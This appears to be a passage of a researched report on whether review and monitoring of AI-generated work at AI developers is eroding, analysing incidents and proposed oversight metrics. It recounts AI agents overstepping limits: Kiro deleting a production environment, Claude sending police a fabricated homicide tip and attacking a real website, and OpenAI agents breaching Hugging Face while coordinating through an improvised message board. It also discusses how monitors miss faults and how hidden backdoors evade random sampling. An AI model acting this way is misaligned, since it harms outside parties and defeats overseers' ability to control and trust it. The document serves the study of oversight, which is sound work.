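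Both designs reduce the harm from a slow response because the agent's work stops if nobody deals with the alert. With an ordinary alert, the agent carries on. On a busy day, however, OpenAI's deadline could give the person on duty a reason to dismiss alerts quickly. If four alerts arrive together and each takes that person ten minutes, the fourth will trigger a pause. Pausing is the safe outcome, but when the alert is a false alarm, it also interrupts someone's work.

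All of these arrangements depend on the monitor noticing the problem. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports gaps in coverage found by testing the system from outside the company. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the monitor is now often a language model itself. The researchers' tests of new models suggest that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

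That makes a block rate hard to interpret. If Anthropic's rate fell from one action in 47,000 to one in 100,000, its agents might be behaving better, or its monitor might be missing more violations. Anthropic could tell the difference only by planting known violations or having people read actions that the monitor had allowed.

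## What do the developers' own incidents show about review?

AI developers seldom publish tests of their own reviewers, but they do publish accounts of faults that their reviewers missed. When reading such an account, it helps to ask whether the volume of AI-produced work was a cause, which check should have caught the fault, whether a person looked at the work, how long the company took to notice the fault, and what it changed afterwards. Most accounts answer several of these questions, but they rarely contain much about volume.

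### Seven weeks of a worse Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Shipped | Undone or fixed | Days live | Why Anthropic's checks passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude thinks less by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which Anthropic accepted |
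| Claude Code clears old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 | Reviewers and tests missed a bug |
| An instruction keeps Claude's messages short | April 16 | April 20 | 4 | Weeks of testing showed no drop in quality |

Code review could hardly have stopped the March 4 change, because the code did what Anthropic intended. The company had misjudged what users wanted. The short-message instruction got through because the tests were too narrow. When Anthropic later ran a broader set, one test showed a 3% drop.

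The bug in the March 26 change is the clearest failure of code review. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude has a record of why it made each edit. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it cleared reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but increasingly without the reasoning behind its actions.

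Anthropic writes that this change got past "multiple human and automated code reviews", several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. These checks probably all missed the bug for the same reason. It appeared only in stale sessions and arose from how three parts of the system interacted. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff trying to reproduce it, who took more than a week to find the cause.

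Anthropic later reran its AI reviewer on the faulty pull requests. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 missed it. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug that Anthropic already knew about, and Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug shipped. Anthropic doesn't report the number of false alarms or how Opus 4.7 did without the extra repositories, so the better model and the additional code could each explain much of the improvement.

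Users noticed the problems before Anthropic understood them. The company began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for silently degrading the product for seven weeks before explaining why. "Silently" is a little unfair for the March 4 change, which Anthropic announced inside Claude Code, but it didn't give a full explanation until late April.

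Afterwards, Anthropic said it would have more employees use the same version of Claude Code as customers, test every change to its standing instructions on each model, and release risky changes more gradually. It also began giving its AI reviewer access to more repositories. None of these measures gives human reviewers more time per change. That makes sense if the reviewers lacked context rather than time, but Anthropic doesn't say how long they spent on the faulty change or how many other changes they had waiting.

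Anthropic also released Claude Code's source code by mistake in March 2026. Developers bundle files for customers and publish them after code review. A file that is harmless in a private repository can be damaging in a public bundle, so the most important check here is for a person or a script to inspect the finished bundle. A team that releases more often has more chances to make this mistake, but that alone doesn't show that volume caused this one.

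### Tests that ran late or not at all

Volume overloaded part of Anthropic's automated testing. CI jobs grew 25-fold in six months, according to Anthropic's post *Agentic coding is straining CI* (September 2026). The company's merges grew at roughly the same pace. The overloaded service works out which tests a change could affect, so that CI doesn't have to run all of them. Anthropic patched it three times before finding a lasting solution.

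Late test results also reportedly let some faulty changes merge. That would be worse than a delay, because engineers who approve a change usually assume that the tests will block it if it breaks something. But the faulty merges are less certain than the overload. In *CI is changing*, written for Depot, a company that sells CI services, Galbraith (2026) mentions only that Anthropic often had to rerun tests unnecessarily.

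Git, the standard source-control tool, couldn't keep up either. Neely (2026) recounts in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)* how a team of seven moved Anthropic's main repository off Git in five months. Neely argues that approval queues and sign-offs are also designed for human speed, and often fail silently when volume rises twelvefold. Overloaded reviewers can keep approving on time, without the slowdown that alerts engineers to an overloaded test service.

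Automated checks can fail silently too. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a night when an engineer learned from a colleague that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning. The colleague turned the flag off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the tests were back. Because skipped tests can't fail, changes could have passed CI without them for most of a day before a person caught the problem.

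In that post, Anthropic reports that Claude now acts as first responder to CI failures and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. That measurement starts only when a person or an alert opens the incident, so for the missing tests it would not have included the hours before the colleague noticed.

The post also says that every pull request has a named human owner and that every change needs approval to merge, but it doesn't say that a person must give the approval. Some changes on the Claude Code team need no human approver, so an outsider can't tell from this rule whether anyone read a particular change.

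### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to calculate their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Orosz quotes the *Financial Times*, whose sources said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

A single decision caused this outage, so volume doesn't explain it. A limit on what Kiro could delete, or a second person's approval for such a drastic change, should have stopped it. The engineers had agreed to let Kiro make changes, but it isn't clear whether anyone expected the deletion. The 13 hours also include the repair, so they are a poor measure of how long detection took.

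Amazon disputes AI's role in its outages. For the December outage, the disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. The agent chose to delete the environment, with access a person had given it. Orosz holds the engineer responsible, much as he would if someone had crashed a server by deleting two lines in a text editor. But he also says that agents can do damage in ways engineers don't expect until they've experienced it, and that companies like Amazon push their staff to use agents for as much work as possible.

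The outages in Amazon's online store are harder to classify. A briefing note for a meeting in March 2026 described a "trend of incidents" and listed several factors, including "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. It is unclear from the quoted parts of the note how many outages involved AI, whether reviewers had approved the changes, or how busy those reviewers were. Amazon responded by requiring senior approval for some engineers' AI-assisted changes, which suggests that it doubted its existing review, whether or not it also doubted the AI.

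### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation. In an automated test, the model had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page gave none.

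Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Someone reviewing the instructions beforehand might have spotted the gap, since forms are so common on the web. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody would have had to anticipate every harmful action.

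A police system filtered out an AI model's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". It disclosed the incident publicly on October 9, 83 days after it happened. Either nobody read the transcript in July or somebody read it and saw nothing wrong.

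Volume may have contributed to that delay. Automated tests like this one are useful because they can visit many pages without a person choosing each one, but they produce so many transcripts that it's hard for people to check what the model did. Anthropic hasn't published enough about who was supposed to read the transcripts to show whether volume was a factor.

Bot Mutiny also reports that Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around websites' restrictions on paid data. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. While access is off, models in these evaluations can't send false tips, so the company doesn't need a reviewer to notice them.

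### Four models on the open internet

In other evaluations, Anthropic's models attacked real systems while they were supposed to be in a simulation. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and that all the cases came from evaluations built by the same outside partner.

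Someone needed to test the connection before the runs began, because careful reading afterwards could not have prevented these attacks. There were also warning signs during the runs. Anthropic writes in its assessment of the incidents that the models sometimes tried to stop the task, and a person watching might have asked why.

Anthropic then built the real-time blocking system described earlier and ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent evaluations. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that where it had used its own sandbox tools, it found no model breaking out to reach outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, without harm to anyone outside.

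That search was for escapes and misconfigurations, and the police tip was neither, because the test was meant to have internet access. A monitor can process every transcript and still miss a kind of harm it wasn't set up to detect.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

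| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still didn't grasp the board's significance in early July |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
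| July 5 | Another alert led responders to a service that agents had taken over | Took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | No one at OpenAI noticed the breach of Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | Linked the breach to its own agents on July 20 |

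OpenAI discovered that it was responsible about a week after the breach and nearly eight weeks after the first signs. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. This is true of the days of the breach, but earlier alerts had reached people, who investigated.

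The evaluation was meant to measure hacking, so traffic that resembled hacking may have seemed normal on June 27, even though the decision made that day looks bad now. The on-call staff may not have known what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But stopping that one run might not have been enough, since OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7 even after finding that agents had taken over a service.

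METR and Redwood Research, which examined activity from July 7 to 13 at OpenAI's request, identified about 1,200 agents that had posted 70,000 messages to one another, according to Forlini. One person would need more than 190 hours to read them all at ten seconds a message. But nobody had to read them all to see that agents were communicating in a way OpenAI hadn't intended. The internal team had already seen that in May, when there was much less to read.

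So this was mainly a failure of triage and communication. As with the GPT-4o release, people noticed that something was wrong, but the work went ahead. OpenAI also wasn't using the monitoring from its public products in these tests, and it believes those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It has since extended monitoring of models' written reasoning and begun centralizing its incident response, which should make it easier to connect a sighting in May with an alert in June.

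### The incidents by cause

| Cause | Incident | Did a person look beforehand? | Time to notice or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Anthropic's overloaded CI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Another kind | Claude Code's reasoning bug | Yes, several reviewers | Fixed after 15 days |
| Another kind | Claude Code's two other changes | Yes, with test results | Undone after 34 and 4 days |
| Another kind | Missing CI tests | Unclear | Most of a day |
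| Another kind | Amazon's December outage | Engineers let the agent act | Interruption lasted 13 hours |
| Another kind | Claude models on the open internet | Unclear | Unclear |
| Another kind | Hugging Face breach | Yes, from late May | About a week after the breach |
| Unclear | Release of Claude Code's source | Unclear | Unclear |
| Unclear | Amazon's store outages, to March 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
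| Unclear | False police tip | Apparently not | About two months |

Volume clearly caused only one of these failures, by overloading a machine. These incidents don't show that human reviewers are coping, because an investigation into a single fault is badly suited to detecting the effects of volume.

Suppose 100 serious faults reach reviewers, who miss 50 of them when they have enough time and 80 when they are rushed, so rushing causes 30 additional failures. Each of the 80 still has its own technical explanation, such as a wrong condition or a missing test, which the company will give in its account of the incident. Nobody can say which 30 a less hurried reviewer would have caught. The reasoning bug in Claude Code could be one of those 30 or one of the 50 that reviewers would have missed anyway.

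### Why the number of incidents can't show a trend

Published incidents are a biased sample of failures, because the public hears about a fault only if somebody notices it and somebody discloses it. Outsiders were involved early in several of these cases. Users complained about Claude Code, and Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Users can't complain about faults that affect only a company's internal work, such as a flawed evaluation script. Faults that reviewers catch usually don't become incidents, so incidents can't show how often review succeeds.

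Companies also differ in how much they publish. Most of the cases in the table come from Anthropic, and none come from Google. That may have more to do with Anthropic's habit of writing about its mistakes than with how well the two companies review their work.

Attention also changes over time. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both reported that their models had attacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A chart of incidents by month would show a jump that summer, partly because companies were looking harder or because disclosure was less embarrassing once a competitor had gone first.

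The number of incidents that become public in a given period is roughly a product of four things:

published incidents = work done × failure rate × share noticed × share published

A rise in published incidents could come from any of these factors. Suppose a developer has 10 published incidents in a month with 75,000 merges and 20 in a month with 900,000, which are about Anthropic's monthly paces in May and at its September peak. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen from one in 7,500 merges to one in 45,000. If the developer also noticed half as large a share of its failures in the second month, the true rate fell by only two-thirds. Counting incidents also gives the false tip the same weight as the breach of Hugging Face.

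A failure rate should also be calculated only over transcripts in which the failure could have occurred. All the cases came from one partner's evaluations, and a model with no route to the internet could not have produced one. The rate among runs of that partner's evaluations must have been far higher than the one in 120 million you get by dividing four models by all 481 million transcripts.

The share of incidents that a company notices is the hardest part to estimate. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the measurements Anthropic published in September, reports that automated monitors covered all of its internal agents' actions in August and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. If those were all blocked actions, people looked at about 1% of the roughly 21,000 blocks that month. The number of known incidents could therefore rise or fall with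 the number of human reviews, even if the agents' behavior didn't change.

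## How could an outsider tell whether review is eroding?

Incident counts can't show whether review is getting worse, so an outsider needs measures of the review process itself. The outsider needs several, because a company can improve almost any one of them without reviewing any better.

### What to measure

Coverage is most useful when a company reports it separately for each level of risk, because an unread fix to a settings menu matters far less than an unread change to the code that filters training data.

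Coverage by risk level can still mislead if the company changes how it rates risk. Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes are high-risk, and people review all of those and half of the other 800. Overall coverage is 60%. If the company's classifier then starts rating 100 of the high-risk changes as low-risk, people still review all of the high-risk tier and half of the low-risk tier, but they review 50 fewer changes in total, and overall coverage falls to 55%. To notice this, an outsider needs to know the size of each tier and re-rate a sample of changes.

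Depth of review is easier to fake. Reviewers who are required to leave comments can have an agent write them, and recorded reading time goes up if someone leaves a change open over lunch. Comparing reading time with the size of the change can at least catch impossibly fast approvals, such as 600 lines in 40 seconds.

The rate at which reviewers block changes can fall because the code got better or because the reviewing got worse:

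| Per 1,000 changes | Before | Better code | Worse review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious faults submitted | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Faults blocked | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Faults that escape | 20 | 10 | 35 |

The number of blocked faults halves either way, but escaped faults fall in one case and rise in the other. Reviewers can also raise their block rate by sending changes back over trivial points.

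One way to count the faults that escape review is to trace each incident back to the change that caused it and record who reviewed that change. Anthropic did a similar analysis for its AI reviewer, and *When AI builds itself* reports that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The same analysis could show how many of the changes that introduced those bugs were approved by a person, and how long that person spent reviewing them. It would still miss unnoticed faults, and to compare old and new changes fairly it would have to count only faults found within, say, 90 days of each merge.

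Average time to detection has a similar flaw, since it leaves out bugs nobody has found. A team's average will get worse if it finds year-old bugs and improve if it stops looking for them.

### Planting faults

An auditor who hides known faults in reviewers' normal work knows exactly what there was to find. Anthropic hid dangerous commands in this way, but its subjects were paid testers, not the engineers who review its own code.

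Planted faults also help estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted faults in a batch of work, along with 30 real ones, and the real faults are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, then the batch probably contained about 50 real faults, and reviewers missed about 20 of them.

This test requires many planted faults. If reviewers find 60 of 100, their true catch rate could be from about 50% to 70%. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes nearly 400 planted faults in each round. If an auditor put that many into a few thousand changes, faults would be unusually common, and the research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would then catch more of them than they normally do. At one planted fault per hundred changes, each round would need nearly 40,000 reviewed changes. Few companies review that many in a reasonable time, though one with Anthropic's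 volume might.

A company that plants faults to test its own reviewers can choose easy ones, such as an obvious crash instead of a subtle error in how code selects training data. The reviewers may hear about the test and temporarily read more carefully. An AI reviewer might recognize a planted fault as a test, as models sometimes do in safety evaluations. It would be better for an outsider to pick the faults and the timing, with someone inside the company ready to remove any that reviewers miss before they reach users or a training run.

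### What 300 clean changes prove

An auditor who can't plant faults can still read a sample of merged changes. Suppose the auditor picks 300 changes at random from those that merged without human review and finds no serious faults. If a share *p* of all such changes had serious faults, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on *p*. For any clean sample of *n* changes, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

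At 30,000 such changes a day, a 1% fault rate would mean 300 faulty changes a day, which the clean sample couldn't rule out. But Anthropic's peak of 30,000 covered all merges, and the company hasn't published how many had no human reviewer. If a fifth had none, the bound would be 60 faulty changes a day.

| Changes sampled, no serious faults found | Upper bound | Faulty changes a day, out of 30,000 | Reading time at 30 minutes each |
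|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 300 | 150 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 1,500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 | 15,000 hours |

For ordinary product code, a sample of about 3,000 seems a reasonable target, because engineers can undo most of the 30 faults a day that might remain. That target is too loose for code that trains or monitors models, so the auditor should sample those changes separately, or read them all if there are few enough. Reading 500 would take 250 hours.

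These bounds assume that the auditor never misses a fault. An auditor who spots only half of the serious faults and finds none in 300 changes can conclude only that the rate is below about 2%. Finding a single fault among 3,000 changes raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, or 47 faults a day. The auditor also has to choose the sample from a complete list of merges, because a company that picks the 300 changes itself can make the result look as good as it likes.

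Random sampling is a poor way to find sabotage. If a model had hidden five backdoors among 900,000 changes in a month, a random sample of 3,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including even one.

### Fourteen proposed metrics and three published ones

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test for that kind of failure in March. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluation results inside a sealed copy of its research environment, then report what share of the attempts its oversight caught. The result would show whether the company could catch sabotage, but not whether its models would attempt it without being told to. The sealed copy may also differ from the company's actual systems.

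Chan and colleagues want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. The gap is one of 14 metrics in their paper on the automation of AI research and its effects. More AI-generated work can widen it even if people review as much as before.

The most direct metric of erosion would use a random sample of AI-generated work, including pull requests, analyses of experiments and records of how someone monitored a training run. For each item, the company would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with that review, what faults turned up, how serious they were and when they were found. The company could then compare the changes people read with the ones they skip, which the Claude Code team's revert figures don't allow. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take companies more effort than their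 other oversight metrics. They also warn that one company's "human review" may be a quick glance and another's a detailed audit.

One proposal for tracking AI's role in sign-off is a short survey each time a company makes a high-stakes decision, such as whether to launch a training run or deploy a model. Respondents would report whether AI drafted the documents, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They might play down AI's role to protect their reputations, but the survey could be part of the existing approval process, so it would add little work.

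In September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own AI development. The table compares them with six of the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed:

| Proposed metric | Closest measurement from Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Share of deliberate sabotage caught in tests | None |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Share of AI research work that Claude leads |
| Researchers' time, including time spent reviewing | None |
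| Faults in AI-generated work, by level of review | None |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Share of agents' actions that monitors block |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | None |

According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously. Another of the three measurements, the share of AI research and development computing power that goes to safety research, was 6% during one week in July. Both measurements help track how fast automation is advancing, but neither measures how well people check the results.

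The remaining measurement, oversight of agents, does concern checking, but automated monitors do nearly all of the checking. According to the Korean summary, verifying the oversight figures would require Anthropic to publish how often its monitors catch known misbehavior and let outsiders attack the system independently.

Anthropic's three measurements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge code review. They don't include the share of merged changes that a person read at each level of risk, the number of changes at each level, or how often the only person involved was the engineer who requested the change. The Claude Code team's October description of its approval tiers partly fills the last row of the table, but it covers one team and doesn't give the size of each tier.

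Companies would collect most of these figures themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organizations check the figures.

### Who gets to look inside?

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much access an outsider can get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

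The assessment examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that was due to AI, so it didn't test whether reviewers catch faults. The same team could have tested this to a limited extent. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks have about 1,100 hours, enough to read 2,200 changes at half an hour each. If they had found no serious faults, the upper bound on the share of changes with serious faults would have been about 0.14%, or 41 of 30,000 changes a day.

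Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

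The right to disclose redactions lets readers know that something is missing, but it doesn't help when a company leaves evidence out of its own report. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal evidence that the public couldn't see. METR didn't assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

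For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let it test internal models and see non-public evidence about the risks from their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public version.

Anthropic said in its September post that it plans a more permanent arrangement, embedding evaluators from several independent organizations with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like the three Anthropic had just published. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also supported independent evaluators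 with employee-like access. Embedded evaluators could take a new random sample every month and compare the results, which a team that leaves after eleven weeks can't do. But they might become reluctant to criticize people they work with every day.

The US government has set deadlines for wider outside auditing. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Both steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The auditors could therefore start a month before common standards exist. Those standards will do little to help detect erosion unless they require companies to record who reviewed what, separate people's approvals from agents', and let the auditor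 choose the samples.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic said its redactions from METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, but also a safety argument, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down. Publishing methods that speed up rivals would work against that slowdown.

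Security is another reason. A detailed list of what agents may do without approval could show an attacker which files to target. A breakdown of the sabotage that monitors miss would help an attacker even more. Tracking how researchers spend their time also raises privacy concerns.

Critics reply that the public has to take the companies' conclusions on trust. Brinsa wrote that after METR's assessment, "the public got the verdict without the evidence". METR said that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much its progress was speeding up. Companies also have money at stake in what they publish. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's June figures on Claude's coding were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public.

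Anthropic has accepted part of this criticism. In September it wrote that developers should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (reported in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

The argument that disclosure helps rivals is much stronger for training methods than for review records. Knowing that people read 70% of Anthropic's high-risk changes wouldn't help a competitor build a better model, but it might embarrass Anthropic. Chan and colleagues classify fault rates by level of review as moderately to highly sensitive, partly because they could reveal weak oversight, which is also why outsiders want them.

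Chan and colleagues suggest, as one compromise, that companies report the more sensitive metrics to governments in confidence and that only industry-wide totals are made public. This would protect individual companies, but it could hide one whose review is eroding. If people read 95% of high-risk changes at five companies and 40% at a sixth, the average would still be about 86%.

Developers sometimes release data they used to guard. OpenAI and then Anthropic recently published how their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, has fallen over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that companies rarely share such data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior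 well enough. A company can calculate loss directly from a training run, but to show that its monitoring is good enough, it would need to publish something like the share of planted faults it catches.
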